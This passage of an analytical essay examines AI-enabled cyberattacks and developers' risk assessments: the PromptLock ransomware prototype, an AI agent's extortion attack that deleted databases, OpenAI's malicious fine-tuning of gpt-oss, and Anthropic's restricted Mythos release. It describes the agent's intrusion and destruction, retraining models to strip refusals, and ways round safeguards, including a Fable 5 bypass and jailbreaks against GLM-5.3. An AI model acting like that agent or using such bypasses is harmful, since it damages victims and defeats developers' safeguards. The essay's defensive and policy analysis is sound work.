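The researchers thought antivirus software would struggle with the design because the models never wrote the same code twice, even from identical instructions. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that no major antivirus product flagged the prototype when the team uploaded it. Cherepanov was less worried, saying in an interview published by ESET that the program requesting the code stays the same, so security software can learn to recognise it, and that the version he had found posed no serious threat. ESET published digital fingerprints for seven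 samples. These protect people only against a program that no criminal was known to be using, but the exercise revealed a gap in detection and let at least one company close it.

Raz and colleagues also recorded how the prototype behaved on the server. They saw none of the heavy disk activity that often reveals ransomware, and attributed this to the prototype targeting only the most valuable files. The evidence is one run in which it encrypted nine files, and almost any program could alter nine files without much disk activity. More usefully, they recommend monitoring who opens sensitive files, planting decoy files, and restricting which programs can contact language models. The last would help against any malware that depends on a model hosted elsewhere, whatever code the model writes.

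Despite these benefits, the paper risks giving criminals a design to copy. The team told CyberScoop that it had withheld scripts, requests to the model and behavioural data for fear of misuse, and NYU said the program would not work outside the laboratory. But the paper still explains the design in considerable detail. This would mainly help a competent programmer who hadn't thought of the idea, whom Shevlane and Dafoe would place in their "Goldilocks zone".

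In the paper's disclosure statement, the team says it released "no usable ransomware samples" and never deployed its work beyond controlled test environments. The upload to VirusTotal is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that statement. ESET obtained the program there and extracted its instructions, and others with the same access could have done the same. The Grover team had asked applicants for their names and purposes before sharing its largest model, but the NYU team did not choose who received its prototype, because it had treated an upload to a shared service as a test. It could have avoided most of the confusion by labelling the file or telling antivirus companies in advance.

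Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the mistaken belief that criminals had made the program brought it wide coverage and got people discussing defences. But false alarms can take up the limited time of national response teams such as ThaiCERT, and defenders who learn that one came from a university may respond more slowly to the next. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

The warning was also not as early as it seemed. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* pointed out that Anthropic had reported real extortion by criminals using its Claude model that same month. The prototype added a version of such an attack that ran on downloaded weights, so no company could stop the attacker by closing an account.

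### What criminals did afterwards

Raz warned that real attackers were probably developing similar tools. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents a Google report as confirmation, because Google's analysts had seen attackers use malware that calls a language model while it runs. NYU has a stake in that reading, and the malware may resemble the prototype only in using a model during the attack.

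A closer parallel came in July 2026, when the cloud-security firm Sysdig described what it considers the first documented extortion attack run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into one server, moved on to another, and encrypted 1,342 configuration records before deleting whole databases. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem in 31 seconds. It sent its commands from outside and did much of what the NYU threat model had excluded, including breaking in, spreading and maintaining access.

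The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent created an encryption key and never saved it, so the victim lost the records and could not have recovered them by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout the currency's documentation, and Clark could not tell whether the model had made this up or the attacker controlled the account. A person had still chosen the victim and set up the infrastructure, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thought this person looked like an amateur (quoted in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

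Later that month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that a follow-up campaign had used a purpose-built file-locking program. Established criminals have also kept using separate software to lock files. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes an attack on a British school in September 2026 by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The attacker retried failed commands after 40 to 101 seconds, no matter how much the commands had changed, but took minutes to start a new task. Baciu, of the security firm Bitdefender, infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries, though Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine. The attacker used a program to encrypt the files but otherwise relied mostly on tools built into Windows. In another case, VPN Central's *IBM links likely AI-generated Slopoly malware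 to Interlock ransomware attack* reports that attackers used a program probably written by AI to stay inside a network for more than a week, then encrypted files with the Interlock group's usual ransomware.

These criminals used AI mostly to get into networks and stay there, which the NYU team had left out. They mostly used ready-made programs for encryption, a job the team had given to the model. Extortionists need encryption they can reverse once a victim pays, and they have little reason to let a model rewrite it for every victim while existing software still gets past defences. The attacks differ so much from the prototype that they are poor evidence of criminals copying it, and a defender who had prepared only for the NYU design would have been watching for the wrong part of the attack.

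## gpt-oss and Inkling, 2025 and 2026: developers play the attacker before release

OpenAI's researchers played the attacker before the company released gpt-oss, the pair of models that the NYU team built into its ransomware prototype. They retrained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, measured what the copies could do, and kept them private. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning and used the results to help decide whether to publish the weights, since it could not recall them after release.

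OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in July that they needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at 117 billion weights, which fit on a single data-centre processor. The smaller model has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

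### Why testing the released version understates the risk

Developers of earlier open-weight models reported how often the model refused unsafe requests as an estimate of possible harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. People had already published "uncensored" copies of many open models.

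One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much this can matter. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well in biology scored higher than the experts.

Testing a model as released measures how dangerous it is before anyone alters it. The worst case is the most dangerous model an attacker could produce through any alteration within their means. Malicious fine-tuning gives a closer estimate of that worst case by trying some of these alterations, but the estimate is still a lower bound, since an attacker may find a more effective one.

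### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The threat model describes an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but can't build an equally good model from scratch. Anyone who could build one would gain little from the release.

The attacker's budget may be closer to the cost of building such a model than this suggests. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the attacker's budget. The imagined attacker's main obstacles would therefore be a lack of know-how and the cost of failed attempts.

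Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in two ways. They trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They also trained it to perform better in biology or cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods, which few real attackers could match. They published only an outline of the procedure, and judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the small help it might give an attacker.

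The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. They thought gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level in that area for some further training to close the gap. In biology, the framework rates a model's capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, help they could not have got otherwise.

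The biology threshold is about novices, but the expert in the threat model is relevant to it because an expert can retrain a model and share the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a single modified copy can give many users a model without safeguards. A novice would then only need to find and run that copy.

### Biology: close to o3, slightly ahead of DeepSeek

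OpenAI compared its retrained model with o3, a stronger closed model of its own, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the ordinary version. The main tests compared the models with human experts.

| Test | Human score for comparison | How the models did |
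|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | The retrained gpt-oss scored higher |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% | All scored higher |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group consensus | All scored between the two |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | All scored lower |
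| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | All scored lower |

The models did well on written knowledge but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge but scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained versions scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

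Most of the improvement from retraining came from ending refusals and better use of a web browser. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help further.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the text from several biology collections. This seems to have had little effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may also gain little by training the model on the missing text, though they did not test this.

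### Cybersecurity: no success on the simulated networks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a prepared program or computer to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges that the copy had not seen, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's.

A harder test used five simulated networks, in which the model had to plan an intrusion and carry out every step. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports no successes even with hints.

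OpenAI ran each test 30 times. Thirty straight failures on one network are compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%, which would give an attacker about a 70% chance of getting in at least once in a dozen attempts. But all 30 attempts failed on each of the five networks, which makes such a high rate unlikely.

The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks, so retraining it to comply gained nothing, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Developers were trying to fix these weaknesses in every new model for ordinary commercial reasons, so there was little reason to expect scores to stay at zero.

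Repeated attempts could make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

### How the results fed the decision

OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss to reach High capability, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

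OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the study, rival companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In its own follow-up tests, OpenAI found these models competitive with gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had made the decision before those two models came out, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance.

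Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, along with safeguards and other evidence. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision and concludes only that the new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited".

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which made the comparison a cautious test of marginal risk. But the comparison did not show how dangerous those models, which attackers could already download, would have been with the same retraining and tools.

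Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need. A good score on a written question about a failed experiment does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. A poor score is more reassuring if the researchers drew out the model's full ability, but Wallace and colleagues list reasons to doubt that they did. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and other researchers had achieved more with better tools. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI did, because its testing ended before August 2025 and anyone who kept the weights can still try methods invented later.

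### What METR could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) reports that it reviewed the method for retraining the model and testing the result, but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. The early draft METR read described experiments on o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet applied the method to gpt-oss.

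METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. The review improved the study. METR pressed for further checks on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test, which made for a more serious attempt to reach a dangerous score.

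The unresolved disagreement was over what counts as High. The model card gives expert scores for individual tests, but OpenAI has not published how many of them a model must beat. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. gpt-oss did worse than experts on ProtocolQA, but without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether beating them would have stopped the release.

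METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR also noted a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights, and OpenAI's study did not cover what others could do with them.

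### Inkling: removing refusals and comparing with other open models

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. It announced a smaller version at the same time but held back its weights until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published those weights on 30 July.

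Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of assessment. The company's own tests covered weapons-related science, hacking, and harmful requests made in text, images and speech across 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders.
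- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

The company also retrained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, and then repeated its weapons and hacking tests.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to "add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This is plausible given the model's general ability. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, scored 82.7%.

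Thinking Machines' retraining study seems less demanding than OpenAI's. The company calls it a test of worst-case capabilities but describes only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its copies to be better at biology and hacking. With gpt-oss, removing refusals accounted for much of the gain in biology but none of the gain in cybersecurity, so a study that only removes refusals could miss what a skilled attacker would add.

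Outsiders also have less to check, because the model card gives conclusions about weapons and hacking but no scores. Its only safety scores come from tests of how the model handles harmful requests, and Thinking Machines warns against relying on refusals because users can train them away. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

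In some ways the assessment was broader than OpenAI's. It covered harm to vulnerable users as well as catastrophic misuse, and the company considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to reach. Inkling has 975 billion weights and needs at least four of Nvidia's top processors, even in compressed form. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) shows that Inkling-Small does slightly better than Inkling on several programming tests and can run on one such processor. An attacker with little money would probably prefer Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines reached the same conclusion about releasing it as it had about Inkling.

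For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. One step would let people retrain a model on the company's servers under monitoring. The company plans to say what findings would stop a release but has not yet done so. It also hopes to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of future models by filtering their training data. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is discouraging, but Thinking Machines cites other research in which removing whole documents on dangerous subjects reduced a model's harmful abilities without affecting unrelated ones.

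### The rising baseline

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any one of them being a clear jump. Suppose developers accept any model that scores at most 4 points above the best one already available, which is about the lead that SecureBio measured for gpt-oss over DeepSeek R1. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 40 points. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so each developer could honestly report no significant advance.

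In 2019 OpenAI raised the baseline for GPT-2 by publishing the smaller versions first, but by 2026 developers were raising it for one another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Thinking Machines could therefore point to stronger models that people could already download, but not to evidence that releasing those models had been safe. If every developer justifies a release by pointing to models already available, the least careful developer sets how much risk the others may take.

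Thinking Machines could fairly answer that withholding Inkling would have protected almost nobody, since anyone could download GLM-5.2. But this is close to the excuse Shevlane and Dafoe had rejected, that somebody else will publish anyway.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and also asked whether it reached High, a fixed limit that stays the same when a competitor publishes a stronger model. METR's complaint matters beyond gpt-oss because outsiders cannot apply OpenAI's thresholds to other developers' models unless OpenAI publishes them.

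### How far open models have moved since the 2025 tests

In November 2025, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

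The institutes used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

OpenAI used five other networks, so one success in ten cannot be compared directly with the 0% of 2025. "The Last Ones" also has no defenders, includes a path deliberately built for the attacker, and gives the model access to the network from the start. Even so, none of the models OpenAI tested in 2025, open or closed, completed any of the five networks without help. A year later, an open-weight model could attack a small, poorly defended network without human guidance. UK AISI and CAISI do not describe any attempt to retrain Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from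 carrying out the attack.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and advertised its skill at finding flaws in software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Defenders can use such a list to repair their software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. The contrast is also weak evidence about open weights in general, since an attacker who has the weights can remove stronger safeguards too.

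Z.ai has since endorsed stricter standards. In a paper published in November 2026, after GLM-5.3 was public, Tse and colleagues from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI argue that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor or restrict use after release, so they should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than developers of closed models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. But closed models improved so much in early 2026 that open models will become far stronger even if the gap stays the same.

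Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

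OpenAI's threat model had assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on retraining. Someone with rented processors and no experience training models could start from a stronger position with Kimi K3.1 Pro than OpenAI's imagined attacker reached with gpt-oss. A skilled attacker might get still more out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by retraining it, but the British test did not measure this.

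The evidence on biology is less complete. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct. For closed models, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an unreleased version of OpenAI's latest model without its biological safeguards. The same kind of test on the leading open-weight models would show what an attacker could get from them after removing the refusals.

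## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: access for defenders first

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it added little to what attackers could already download. In April 2026 Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about a far stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to offer it to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they could repair it before other companies built similar models.

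### What Anthropic measured

A zero-day is a flaw that a program's developers don't know about. To do harm with one, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw, for example to take control of the machine. Anthropic's previous model was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for restricting it.

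Finding flaws with the model took little expertise. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $20,000 is a better estimate of what an attacker would pay. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Such a model would help many people who could not have found these flaws themselves.

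In one of the most quoted results, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The figure is less alarming because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test used only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the browser's other defences. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Outside testers found that the model could take over a small company network with no active defenders, but at first it failed on a simulated industrial system.

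Anthropic's policy on severe risks did not require it to withhold the model. The company chose to do so because of the cybersecurity results.

### Why repairers came first

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the decision with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 out of general caution about a model whose effects nobody knew. Anthropic had a list of specific flaws that an attacker could use. Its first partners were also mostly companies that could fix the vulnerable software, whereas in 2019 the Grover team and OpenAI shared their large models mainly with academics who studied attacks.

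Giving defenders access first makes sense because a software patch written in April still works in December, whichever model an attacker uses to look for the flaw. Defenders against machine-written text had no such lasting fix. Carlini and colleagues also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course after a difficult transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if developers release models carelessly.

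### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own programs and the open-source software they depend on for flaws, test their defences with simulated attacks, and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

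The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They accessed it over the internet, so unlike Grover's recipients, they never had the weights. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers that detect three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as making a computer worm; those sometimes legitimate but very dangerous, such as writing exploits; and those usually legitimate, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any automatically, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. The scheme therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and quickly noticing misuse by a partner or someone with a stolen login.

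Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

### How access widened

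Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, is older than the model Anthropic introduced in June under two names. Claude Fable 5 is the public version, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
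| Early June | Fable 5 | The public |
| Early June | Mythos 5 | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a US government order |
| Late June | Mythos 5 | Some partners, with government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access restored |
| October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security professionals who pass checks, in three tiers |

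When a user asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous subjects, a weaker model answers. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Ten days later, Fable 5 was already on the market. Anthropic said that testers had by then spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but that it expected somebody would eventually find one.

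In August, the company added a $35 million fund for free use by open-source developers and others protecting critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The October tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), replaced a list of chosen partners with something closer to an application process.

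### The US government takes a part

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government would also help choose the trusted partners, a choice Anthropic had largely made for itself in April. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

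Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement through export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to its Fable and Mythos models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that access to its other models was unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview.

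The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a set of programs and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

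There is a case for acting quickly, because a bypass that really unlocked the model would have given its hacking abilities to anyone with an account. But nationality is a poor way to judge who is dangerous. The order excluded a foreign engineer repairing a power company's software and, as written, would have let an American criminal keep an account. It also forced a general withdrawal, which took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had made it for.

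By 27 June the department had let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, though it maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports. Officials could make and reverse these decisions only because the companies held the weights, and they could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, whose weights were already public.

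### Can outsiders check the claims?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws the model had found. Describing those flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the descriptions instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the string. When Anthropic later publishes a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash, but not whether the flaw is serious. Hashes also don't always establish when Anthropic found a flaw, because according to its ledger of findings, the date beside a hash may be earlier than the date Anthropic computed it.

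The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to being asked to trust figures without the details. Epoch AI compared models on about fifteen cybersecurity tests and called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, which supports Anthropic's claim about exploits. Schneier and Epoch AI could both be right, since finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws.

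The model's severity ratings look too high, although in April contractors agreed exactly with them in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved such a rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at flaws that the software's maintainers had also rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% such a rating. Maintainers are better placed to know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

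Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. They disagree partly because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. That definition is reasonable for judging the model's accuracy, but the resulting figure overstates how much safer the software has become.

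### Who was left out

All eleven outside launch partners were American, and ten were large companies. Anthropic planned to add British banks in April, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU agency with access, was not due to join until June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The 150 organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included water, power and healthcare providers.

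Anthropic answers that repairing widely used software also protects people who never use the model. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a serious attack on just that partner could affect more than 100 million people. The repairs help a hospital if its suppliers are partners and it installs their updates promptly, but they don't protect software the hospital wrote itself. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the strongest tools, far more than it could admit one by one.

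### How much time defenders gained

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Its disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between telling a maintainer about a flaw and publishing the details. If other companies catch up in six months and the maintainer needs the full 135 days, defenders have about seven weeks to find the flaw, check it and write the report. Users also need time to install the patch.

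Most open-source flaws have not been patched that fast. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws found by its models. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629 that it knew of, about 12%. That was up from 421 around the start of September, or roughly 100 more a month. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take more than three years. Some reports will turn out to be wrong and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog is smaller. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

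Fixing most of a program's flaws also protects it less than one might expect, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 20 usable flaws and its developers patch each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A head start therefore helps organisations like Mozilla most, since they have paid staff and control their own code.

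Delay is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and an attacker could have been among them.

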